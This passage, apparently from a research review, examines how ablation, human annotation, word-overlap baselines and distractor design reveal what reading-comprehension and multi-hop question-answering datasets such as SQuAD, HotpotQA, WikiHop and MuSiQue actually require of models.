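Retraining removes more than half of the loss from either kind of shuffling on both datasets, so most of that loss came from unfamiliarity with shuffled text. After retraining, removing function words or word order within sentences lowers performance more on SQuAD than on the multi-hop dataset. One would expect the opposite if multi-hop questions simply required closer reading.

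On HotpotQA, though, BERT's F1 rose from 63.6 on ordinary text to 66.8 on shuffled text. Shuffling cannot add evidence, but it may add a cue. To keep the answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut each sentence into chunks as long as the answer and shuffled the chunks. With the two-word answer "Ellen Marsh", the second Carrow sentence becomes the chunks "Ellen Marsh", "designed it", "after Paul", "Reed turned", "the job" and "down". The answer always stays whole, but here the name Paul Reed is split. A model trained on thousands of such passages could learn that an unbroken name is more likely to be the answer, or learn how long the answer should be. Sugawara and colleagues do not test for this, so the 5% gain is poor evidence that word order is useless in HotpotQA.

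A retrained model's score is not an upper limit on what a model could achieve. On RACE, the school-exam dataset, the content-words score fell from 62.0% to 58.4% after retraining because the training had not converged in the time allowed.

### What people can solve and restore

Sugawara and colleagues also examined whether people could solve the edited questions, using 20 from SQuAD 1.1 and 20 from RACE that BERT had answered correctly in their original form. They counted a question as solvable by people if the edited passage still reasonably justified the answer.

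| Edit | SQuAD: people | SQuAD: BERT | RACE: people | RACE: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Anonymised vocabulary | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled inside each sentence | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |

If both people and BERT can answer a question without the missing information, the question is probably easy. If only BERT can, it may be using a cue that people don't notice. One RACE passage describes a teacher, Chris Ulmer, who begins class by calling up each pupil for praise and a high-five. Shuffling the words across the passage turns it into gibberish, and the annotators judged the question unsolvable. BERT still chose the option saying that he praises his students one by one.

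If BERT had solved every shuffled RACE question that people could solve and guessed among the four options on the rest, it would have scored about 48%. It actually scored 75%, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the result. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the answer options contain biases, and in a separate test BERT beat random guessing on RACE and other multiple-choice datasets even without the passage.

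The differences on SQuAD are too small to interpret. A score of 70% on 20 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. The sample also favours BERT, since it contains only questions that BERT had got right. With words shuffled across the passage, BERT scored 35.9 on the whole of SQuAD and 53.3 on this sample. The test included no HotpotQA questions, so it cannot show whether people find multi-hop questions harder to solve from damaged text.

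The annotators also checked whether they could guess the deleted words, because a reader who restores them may then use the skill that the edit was supposed to rule out. They could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but they never needed those words to find the answer. They could restore almost nothing after the other three edits. Guessing deleted words therefore did not seem to undermine the method, at least for human readers.

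### Ablation with large language models

The assumption that an ablation really removes information is less safe for recent models, which can sometimes reconstruct what was removed. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could almost completely restore sentences in which the letters of every word had been scrambled, and that it kept most of its accuracy when answering questions about such text. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of 150 passages with nonsense. GPT-5.1's translations back into English resembled the originals much more closely than they resembled other passages of the same genre. In one demonstration, a model recovered most of a passage about American federal law after every content word was replaced with BLANK. This is close to the "function words only" ablation,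 on which BERT scored 17.4 F1 in SQuAD. Only models trained to reason at length did such reconstruction well, and models without instruction training could not do it at all.

The restored text tends to have the right outline but the wrong details. The legal passage was about labels on hearing aids, and the translation put the labels on cigarettes. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a nonsense version of an American football story published that same day. The edit had kept the numbers, and the model correctly inferred 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it turned the Steelers into the Giants and the Dolphins into the Eagles. After such an edit, a model might still answer a question about the general course of events, but it would fail an extractive question asking for the team. That difference would reflect what the model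 can guess, but it could easily be mistaken for a difference in how much reading the two questions require.

Models can succeed on scrambled text without restoring its order. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) gave models science questions together with the two facts needed to answer them. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 scored 90% with the facts and 55% without them, so it was clearly using them. Shuffling the words inside each fact made little difference. Yet when asked to put shuffled facts back in order, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, so the words alone were apparently enough to answer the questions. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found something similar when models had to extract an answer from a written chain of reasoning on competition mathematics. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% with the chain's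 words in random order, and below 3% with random words in their place.

Memory also weakens the rule, because a model that has memorized the answer will pass any ablation, even if a first-time reader would need the missing information. *GRASP* (2026) reports that, without passages, Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA and much worse on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset with stricter construction. Some newer benchmarks include a check for this. *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of questions on epidemiology papers, compares scores with the right article, a wrong article, no article, and the answer options alone. Scores collapsed without the right article on one part of the benchmark, but on another part models kept much of their score from the question and options.

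Retraining is also harder for large models, and an easier substitute does not seem to work. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found that showing a model a few worked examples with words missing helped it no more consistently than showing it intact ones. Without retraining, the loss from unfamiliar text can't be separated from the loss from missing information. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted function words from MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5%, losing more than a third of its lead over guessing. They then had GPT-4o delete only the function words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary to the meaning, and Llama still fell to 40.3%. If those deletions removed no information, that 2.7-point loss came from the unfamiliar text.

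Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, altered the model instead of the text. They identified the roughly 1% of certain weights in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for an ability such as deduction, set them to zero, and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing was lost on each of ten benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing the weights for recalling knowledge reduced performance more than removing those for quantitative reasoning. This method avoids unnatural text, but a different model might use other abilities to solve the same problems, so the result cannot establish what GSM8K requires.

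None of these studies repeats the comparison of SQuAD with HotpotQA. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent counterpart to the anonymisation test. It replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, so that London became location 1 throughout a text, and tested five models on eleven benchmarks. On RGB, which requires finding answers in a set of documents that includes irrelevant ones, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning over long stories, it scored 0.70 with and without anonymisation. The other four models also dropped sharply on RGB and changed by no more than 0.03 on MuSR. BERT had shown the opposite pattern, losing more on the multi-hop dataset.

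The reversal probably has more to do with how models must handle names in each task than with reasoning. An average RGB input mentions 35 different names or similar details, and a MuSR input about nine. RGB answers are also often names, so the model has to return exactly the right label for the scoring program to convert it back, and models sometimes invented labels. In MuSR, the model mostly just needs to tell the characters apart. When Deußer and colleagues replaced every name with the same blank marker, GPT-4o mini's MuSR score dropped to 0.52.

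## Annotating the reasoning that questions call for

Researchers can also judge what a dataset requires by reading its questions and recording what a person must do to answer them. Schlegel and colleagues designed their framework to make these judgements comparable across datasets. An annotator marks each question's supporting sentences and labels the reasoning, outside knowledge and linguistic features involved. A simple program then tries to find these sentences, mainly from the words they share with the question. A label describes how a careful person would reach the answer, so it cannot show that an easier way exists, as a successful input ablation can. The program partly fills this gap by measuring how well word matching finds the supporting sentences.

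### Labels for 300 questions

Schlegel and colleagues applied the framework to six datasets published between 2016 and 2019. To choose them, they set a minimum number of citations, grouped the candidates by answer format, drew one at random from each of the four groups and added two more from the pool. The six were HotpotQA, DROP, ReCoRD, NewsQA, MultiRC and MS MARCO. MultiRC's writers had to base each multiple-choice question on several sentences. MS MARCO pairs each query typed into a search engine with ten web passages.

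They sampled 50 questions from each dataset, each with a different passage. The first author labelled all 300, and the second labelled a fifth of them as a check. Agreement, measured as F1 over the labels, was 0.82 overall and ranged from 0.73 on ReCoRD to 0.88 on HotpotQA. An F1 of 0.82 means that 82% of each author's labels matched the other's, if both used equally many. That is good agreement for a scheme with dozens of labels, although both authors had helped to design it.

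A question gets a reasoning label only if the passage does not state the answer. For example, "How many total points were scored in the game?" counts as arithmetic if the reader has to add 27 and 24. If the passage gives the total as 51, the question counts as plain retrieval.

| Share of answerable questions | HotpotQA | DROP | MultiRC | ReCoRD | NewsQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
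| Retrieval | 26% | 18% | 60% | 62% | 100% | 87% |
| Operations (combining, comparing, filtering, counting) | 72% | 16% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Arithmetic | 6% | 68% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cause and effect | 0% | 0% | 30% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ruling out every other option | 0% | 0% | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Negation | 0% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledge from outside the passage | 16% | 40% | 22% | 38% | 16% | 10% |

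These figures come from the paper's detailed counts, which differ slightly from its main text. The text gives 80% for operations in HotpotQA, which adds the percentages for four narrower labels. Some questions have two of those labels, so only 36 of the 50 (72%) have at least one. The text also gives 32% for causal reasoning in MultiRC, but the detailed count is 15 of 50 (30%).

Reasoning appears mostly where a dataset's makers asked for it. HotpotQA's writers had to use two articles, and DROP's had to write questions that called for operations on numbers. In NewsQA, which is extractive like SQuAD, the passage states every answer in the sample. But the categories are imprecise, since a quarter of the HotpotQA questions and most of those in ReCoRD, a commonsense dataset, also count as retrieval. The samples of 50 are also small, so HotpotQA's 72% is compatible with a true share of about 58%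 to 83%, and a label that never appears in a sample could apply to as much as about 7% of the dataset.

Negation is rare in all the datasets, as are other words that change a sentence's meaning but barely alter its wording, such as "almost". Later tests insert such words deliberately.

The annotators judged the expected answer wrong or debatable for 46% of the MS MARCO questions, 42% in NewsQA, 38% in MultiRC, 26% in HotpotQA, 10% in DROP and 8% in ReCoRD. For one NewsQA question, which asks where a person was killed on Friday, the expected answer is "Arkansas", although the passage also names Van Buren County. Editing a passage could make a model switch from one defensible answer to another, which the scorer would count as a loss of robustness.

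### Finding the evidence by shared words

The program is a logistic regression, a standard method that combines weighted features into a probability. It uses five features of each sentence:

- the number of words it shares with the question
- the length of the longest phrase it shares with the question
- whether it is the only sentence containing some word from the question
- whether it is the only sentence containing some two-word phrase from the question
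- its place in the passage

The last feature is a position cue, so the program does not rely on word overlap alone. For each dataset, Schlegel and colleagues trained the program on all the sampled questions except one, tested it on the remaining question, and repeated this for every question.

| Finding supporting sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
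| MultiRC | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| ReCoRD | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| NewsQA | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| MS MARCO | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Precision and recall here count sentences instead of words. Each figure is an average over questions, so F1 does not follow exactly from the other two columns.

It would be a mistake to read the F1 column as a ranking of how strong the cues are, because F1 also depends on how many sentences are supporting. If a share p of the sentences is supporting, a program that picks every sentence has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

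F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Selecting every sentence gives an F1 of 0.57 when two of five sentences are supporting, but only 0.10 when two of forty are. Supporting sentences are a similarly small share of HotpotQA's ten-paragraph passages, so an F1 of 0.26 there may be a larger improvement over selecting every sentence than a much higher score on short passages.

Recall was about the same on HotpotQA as on MultiRC, but F1 was lower on HotpotQA because more of the picked sentences were wrong. At HotpotQA's rates, if a question had two supporting sentences among forty, about six sentences would be picked, one of them supporting. This narrows the search usefully, especially since HotpotQA's makers chose the irrelevant paragraphs for their similarity to the question.

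The question about Marietta Air Force Station shows how a cue can remain despite that precaution. It asks for the 2010 population of the city 2.1 miles southwest of the station. A careful reader learns from one paragraph that the station is 2.1 miles northeast of Smyrna, Georgia, reverses the direction to identify Smyrna as the city, and finds its census figure, 51,271, in another paragraph. This is the only one of the 300 questions that the annotators labelled as spatial reasoning.

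Simply counting shared words leads to the wrong paragraph. The sentence with the answer shares three main words with the question ("2010", "population" and "city"), while a sentence about RAF Warmwell, a former airfield in Dorset, shares five ("air", "force", "station", "miles" and "southwest"). But "2010" occurs only in the sentence with the answer. "Southwest" also occurs only once, but the Warmwell sentence that contains it has no population figure. A program that looks for "2010" near "population" therefore finds 51,271 without working out which city the question means.

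A question can also need reasoning after word matching has found its evidence. DROP has both the highest F1 and the most arithmetic. One of its questions is how many touchdowns the Giants scored in the first half. In the relevant sentence, the Giants take the lead in the second quarter, with Brandon Jacobs getting "a 6-yard and a 43-yard TD run". The team's name helps to find this sentence, but the reader still has to know that TD means touchdown, place the second quarter in the first half, and count two runs. If a model scores lower on such questions after an edit, it may have missed the relevant sentence, or found it and miscounted.

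### Skill labels for SQuAD

Schlegel and colleagues left SQuAD out because models had already passed human scores on it, so their results give no direct comparison between SQuAD and the reasoning datasets. Wu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the framework, nevertheless cite the framework paper in their 2025 paper to support the claim that the SQuAD datasets are relatively simple because they "lack challenging features". The framework paper is not evidence for this, although SQuAD may well be simple. The features it reports as lacking, words that change a sentence's meaning, were scarce in all six datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), the published version of the 2025 paper, again treats those two datasets as more complex than SQuAD.

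The 2018 study by Sugawara and colleagues does include skill labels for SQuAD. The researchers split the questions in each of 12 datasets into hard ones, which neither the answer-type nor the word-overlap heuristic could answer, and easy ones. They then examined 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which group a question belonged to. They set aside questions that were unsolvable or ambiguous, or that had only one candidate answer. They labelled each remaining question with the minimum skill needed to choose the right answer, and noted separately whether answering it required drawing on several sentences or clauses.

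| Skill needed | SQuAD, easy | SQuAD, hard | RACE, easy | RACE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 59.1% | 21.7% | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 18.2% | 26.1% | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Everyday or world knowledge | 22.7% | 47.8% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| Grasping the whole text or the author's role | 0% | 0% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Mathematics or logic | 0% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Several sentences or clauses (separate label) | 22.7% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 76.7% |

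Hard questions make up 15.7% of SQuAD and 58.8% of RACE. Weighting the columns by those shares suggests that word matching is enough for about 53% of SQuAD's valid questions and 11% of RACE's, while about 22% of SQuAD's and 69% of RACE's require several sentences or clauses. These estimates support the common view that SQuAD requires less reasoning than a school exam, but they are rough because each column is based on 30 questions or fewer.

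Within SQuAD, the labels fit the reasoning explanation less well. Hard questions needed outside knowledge more often than easy ones (11 of 23, compared with 5 of 22), but they did not require several sentences more often (4 of 23, compared with 5 of 22). In ten of the other eleven datasets, all except NewsQA, hard questions did require several sentences more often. The difference in word matching is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used word overlap to separate easy questions from hard ones.

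The labels, which describe what a person would need to answer a question, also predict a model's results only weakly. Across the datasets with extracted or free-form answers, BiDAF's score had a correlation of 0.27 with the word-matching label, −0.29 with the knowledge label and −0.12 with the multiple-sentence label. Squaring these correlations shows that the labels individually account for about 7%, 8% and 1% of the variation in scores. For the model that answered the multiple-choice questions, none of the skill labels correlated significantly with its score.

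### Harder passages and harder questions

A simpler explanation is that models struggle on datasets whose passages are longer or harder to read. Comparing existing datasets is a poor test of this, because different kinds of writers wrote the questions under different instructions. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, therefore had paid online workers write 4,340 four-option questions under the same rules, about passages from seven sources ranging from children's stories to graduate admission exams. For half of the questions, the writers tried to fool a model that answered as they wrote. The researchers defined difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight other models.

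The gap between human and model accuracy was largest on the children's stories. On questions whose answers human checkers agreed on, people scored 95.8% and the models 74.7%, a difference of 21.1 points. The gap was 14.8 points for the graduate exam passages and smallest, at 11.0, for articles from the magazine *Slate*. Passage length had almost no correlation with difficulty (r = 0.01). Reading level, calculated from the length of words and sentences, had a correlation of −0.08, which is statistically significant because there were so many questions but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, harder text went with slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because people made more mistakes on it.

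The type of question made more of a difference. In a labelled sample of 980 questions, those involving numbers, logic, or places and times were more common among the hard questions than the easy ones, whether or not the writers had been trying to fool a model. When the researchers measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no type was significantly harder than the others. Questions involving numbers, logic, or places and times were therefore a particular problem for the models, which were versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT.

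The finding on length does not rule out length as a cause of HotpotQA's large losses under ablation, because the 2022 study used passages without added irrelevant paragraphs.

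## Whether multi-hop questions need several steps

The irrelevant paragraphs in HotpotQA affect how many steps a question takes. If none of them contains a plausible wrong answer, a solver can find the right one without the intermediate steps.

### Bridge and comparison questions

About 80% of HotpotQA's questions are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023). In a bridge question, one paragraph identifies the person or thing to look up in another. A comparison question, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", requires a fact about each person or thing being compared.

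Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a bridge question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese nature reserve. The intended route is to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then to find the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in another.

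However, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A solver that looks for an animal's former name finds "pygmy chimpanzee" without reading about the reserve. Adding a paragraph about another renamed animal would remove this shortcut, because the solver would have to know which animal the reserve protects. The number of steps a question needs therefore depends on the passage as well as the question.

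Comparison questions are harder to reduce to one step, since Conan Doyle's date of birth alone does not show whether he was born before someone else. Some still need only one paragraph. A reader can answer "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" from the paragraph about the one who was.

### Answering without the starting point

WikiHop, a 2018 dataset of more than 40,000 questions, shows how well a model can do using answer type alone. Each question is a database entry with a blank to fill, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The solver is supposed to start from the named person or thing and follow links between Wikipedia articles.

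Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first token of each WikiHop question, which in the Henry VI example is "country_of_citizenship". BiDAF scored 47.5 F1, compared with 49.3 for the full question, so it kept 96% of its score. On SQuAD it kept only 19%. A WikiHop token is more informative than a word like "when" because it specifies the exact relation, but it doesn't identify the person whose citizenship is in question. BiDAF could not have followed a chain from Henry VI without knowing that the question was about him, so it could get nearly all of its score without the intended reasoning. It also got about half the questions wrong, and those may well need more steps.

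In WikiHop's original format, which lists candidate answers, a model can answer many questions without reading the passages. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model on only the questions and candidates. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that read the passages scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. For example, one question asks for Navarro's employer, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could be an employer.

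Chen and Durrett then converted HotpotQA to multiple choice by adding nine names taken at random from each question's paragraphs, so guessing would score 10%. The model without passages scored 68.0%, and a version of BiDAF that read them scored 70.0%. The questions had not changed, so the new options must have supplied most of the cues. The same version of BiDAF reached 76.0% when it was trained to extract answers from the text and then tested on the options. Training on multiple choice had apparently encouraged it to rely on the options.

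### Reading one piece at a time

Chen and Durrett estimated how many questions require connecting sentences by using a model that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. Because the model never processed two sentences together, it could not connect them.

| Answer sentence found | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
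| Best model reading sentences separately | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks for the city where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. Answering it is meant to require a sentence linking the family to The Oberoi Group. But the sentence with the answer, Delhi, describes the group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that word overlap is enough to find it. The percentages somewhat overstate how many questions such a model could answer, since it only had to find the right sentence, which may contain several plausible answers.

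Min and colleagues had a version of BERT answer HotpotQA questions while reading one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely it was that the paragraph contained none. They took the final answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system in their comparison, which could combine paragraphs. It still scored 52.1 when they cut each question to five words, starting with the question word.

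People can also skip steps. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the paragraph containing the answer and eight irrelevant paragraphs, but not the other relevant one. The students scored 82.1 F1, and another group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. To find out why the missing paragraph mattered so little, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand.

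| Bridge questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Need several steps | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? Several universities appear in the paragraphs. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? Only one actress in the paragraphs held one. |
| Redundant details | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? It has one founder. |
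| Single fact | 8% | When did Poison release a certain album? |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% | – |

The 27% comes from only 100 questions, so the true share could be about 19% to 36%. The students' small loss suggests that they also got many of the multi-step questions right, perhaps by guessing between two or three universities. Better distractors could make the 35% require several steps, but questions with redundant details would remain single-step whatever the other paragraphs contained.

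Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model did worse on comparison questions. They classed 45% of these questions as multi-hop, and the model scored 54.5 F1 on them, close to the score from choosing between the two options at random. For another 36%, whether one paragraph is enough depends on the facts. "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" can be answered from one paragraph if that paragraph shows that one of them is not a magazine.

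### Adding better distractors

Min and colleagues tried to replace the weak distractors automatically. From 50 paragraphs that shared words with the question, they chose the eight that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. Training it on passages with similar distractors raised the score to 60.1, although the model still could not combine paragraphs. The new distractors had disrupted the cues the model was using, but it could learn others.

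Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions, then wrote distractors to fit each question's shortcut. For example, one question asks for the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier. The first paragraph says that he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the second says that the company is headquartered in Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions headquarters, so a solver can find the answer by searching for that word.

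Their method, AddDoc, copies the paragraph with the answer, then replaces the answer with a similar word, turning Mumbai into Delhi, and the company's name with an unrelated article title. The new paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with headquarters in Delhi. A search for "headquarters" now finds a second result, but Warrier did not work at this company, so the correct answer is still Mumbai. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found none in which the fake answer had become correct.

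They added four such paragraphs for each supporting paragraph that contained the answer and removed irrelevant ones to keep the total constant. They compared a standard model with one designed to focus on different parts of the question in two steps. They also trained versions of each to mark the supporting sentences.

| Exact match | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: AddDoc | Trained with AddDoc: original | Trained with AddDoc: AddDoc |
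|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Standard, marks supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The standard model lost 37% of its score, and in 96.3% of the cases where AddDoc made it fail, its answer included text from a fake paragraph. This is good evidence that it was using the shortcut, because the fake paragraphs fit the second half of the question but not the first. Training the model to mark supporting sentences cut the loss to 21%, presumably because it then also had to find the paragraph about Warrier.

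The recovery after training is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to connect the paragraphs or to recognise AddDoc's substitutions. Jiang and Bansal removed one giveaway by adding a genuine paragraph with the same title as each fake, but a fake might still stand out in other ways, for example by describing a technology company named after a racing circuit. AddDoc also cannot make some questions require several steps. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph states both that *The Babadook* was her debut and who produced it.

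### Disconnected reasoning

A model that reads one paragraph at a time shows that a shortcut exists. To estimate how much of an ordinary model's score shortcuts could explain, *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) defined disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles separate parts of the evidence independently and then combines the results, without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

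Their example question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A connected solver finds the year, 1947, and looks for a country that gained independence then. A disconnected solver finds the only sentence about a country's independence and answers "India". It can also identify both supporting facts by separately finding the only sentence about the start of the Cold War.

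The DiRe test (short for "disconnected reasoning") checks for this in five steps. Let C be the whole passage, and f₁ and f₂ its two supporting paragraphs.

1. Give the model C without f₁, and record its answer and confidence.
2. Give it C without f₂, and record the same.
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence and score it against the correct one.
4. For each question, take the lower of this score and the model's score on the full passage.
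5. Average the results over all questions.

The average estimates how much of the model's score could come from disconnected reasoning. Step 4 prevents the model from earning credit for questions that it gets wrong with the full passage. In the bonobo example, a model without the reserve paragraph could still answer "pygmy chimpanzee" confidently. Without the bonobo paragraph, it might give a different answer with less confidence. The test would keep "pygmy chimpanzee" and count the question as solvable without connecting the two paragraphs.

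A question's n supporting facts can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is three ways for three facts and seven for four. A question counts as solvable in the test if any of these divisions gives the right answer.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after Trivedi and colleagues subtracted its disconnected score. A much simpler and older neural model had about the same remainder, so XLNet's higher total came mostly from questions that do not require connecting facts. Unfamiliar input does not seem to explain the result, because the estimates barely changed when the researchers first trained the models on 1% or 5% of the shortened passages. The researchers also checked the test with a model that could read only one paragraph at a time, and it scored nearly the same as on ordinary HotpotQA.

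XLNet may still have connected facts for more than 17.5 points' worth of answers. It could have scored the other 54.4 points without connecting facts, but it may have connected them when it had the full passage. The test also penalises a model that has already learned one of the missing facts.

Trivedi and colleagues then changed the task so that disconnected reasoning would score lower. Each question comes with three passages, one containing both supporting paragraphs and two each missing one of them. The model must identify which passages contain enough information, and it gets credit for its answer only if it classifies all three correctly. A model that goes straight to India's independence doesn't use the Cold War paragraph, so it may not detect when that paragraph is missing. XLNet trained specifically for disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the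 new version, so the change reduced the problem considerably but left much of it in place.

### MuSiQue

The same group next built a dataset from the steps upwards. The argument in Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, starts with some arithmetic. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ, if the steps are independent, so skipping pays unless:

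r < pᵏ

If p is 0.9 and a question has four steps, a model that works through all of them succeeds about 66% of the time. A model that can answer the last step without the others 70% of the time does better by skipping them.

MuSiQue took single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and joined two when the answer to the first appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

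Before joining a pair, they tested each half with trained models. For the second question, they hid the linking name, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and supplied the right paragraph with nine distractors. They rejected the pair if the models could usually still find the answer, Pohamba. For the first question, they withheld all the paragraphs, to exclude questions that the models could answer from memory or from patterns in the wording. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, compared with 74.5% of the first, which suggests that simply joining two questions seldom forces a solver to use both.

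Paid workers turned the surviving combinations into 24,814 natural questions with two to four steps. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The makers found distractors by searching with the single-step questions after deleting the linking names, so that the results would resemble the evidence without revealing how the steps connect. They also kept single-step questions, answers and paragraphs from appearing in both training and test data.

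The comparison covered MuSiQue and two older datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. According to *ConRAG* (2026), 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions, some of which use rules such as "a father's father is a paternal grandfather". Trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset, the best model scored 79.8 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 49.8 on MuSiQue. People scored 83.2 and 78.0, so the model trailed them by 3.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 28.2 on MuSiQue. A model limited to one paragraph scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the older datasets.

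That last result is the best evidence that the filters worked, because the overall fall has other possible causes. MuSiQue has twice as many paragraphs per question as the other two datasets, and many of its questions have more steps than HotpotQA's. The filters might also have made MuSiQue unusually hard for the kind of model used in filtering, but an older neural model of a different type did even worse, at 13.6 F1. The filters did not remove every shortcut. When Trivedi and colleagues retrained the filtering models on the finished training data and applied them to the validation questions, 21.0% of the second questions could now be answered with the linking name hidden.

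### Training on the steps

If models skip steps because training rewards only the final answer, rewarding the steps as well might help. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a model to identify supporting sentences and to produce the facts linking question to answer, such as "Charles of Valois – father – Philip III of France". This raised its F1 score from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on a 4,588-question subset of HotpotQA.

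Adding a sentence to each paragraph tested whether the model still relied on answer position. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, an unrelated sentence lowered exact match by 13.4% for a model trained only on answers and by 8.9% for one also trained on the reasoning steps. On the HotpotQA subset, training on the steps increased the drop caused by an unrelated sentence (from 3.0% to 5.1%) but reduced the drop caused by a related one (from 4.0% to 1.3%). This inconsistency is not surprising, because the subset has only 917 test questions and a weaker position cue.

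Training on the steps did not help when Ho and colleagues changed the questions. They asked for one step alone, such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?", or reversed a comparison, from "born first" to "born later". On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match fell by 48.5% for the answer-only model and by 53.6% for the model trained on everything. The second model produced the correct linking facts for 6,450 of the altered questions but answered only 2,420 of those correctly, so it had learned to state the steps but not to use them to answer.

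Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) got very different results from reversed comparisons in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*. Their models had trained on questions with both "earlier" and "later". RoBERTa-large scored 99.4 F1 on the original comparisons and 98.9 when they swapped the comparing word for its opposite, while the smallest BERT model fell from 68.2 to 45.3. Larger models could therefore compare two values when the word was familiar. When the opposites did not occur in training, RoBERTa-large fell to 77.2. Choosing randomly between two options would score about 50, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing. A person who understands "younger" would not have this trouble with "more junior".

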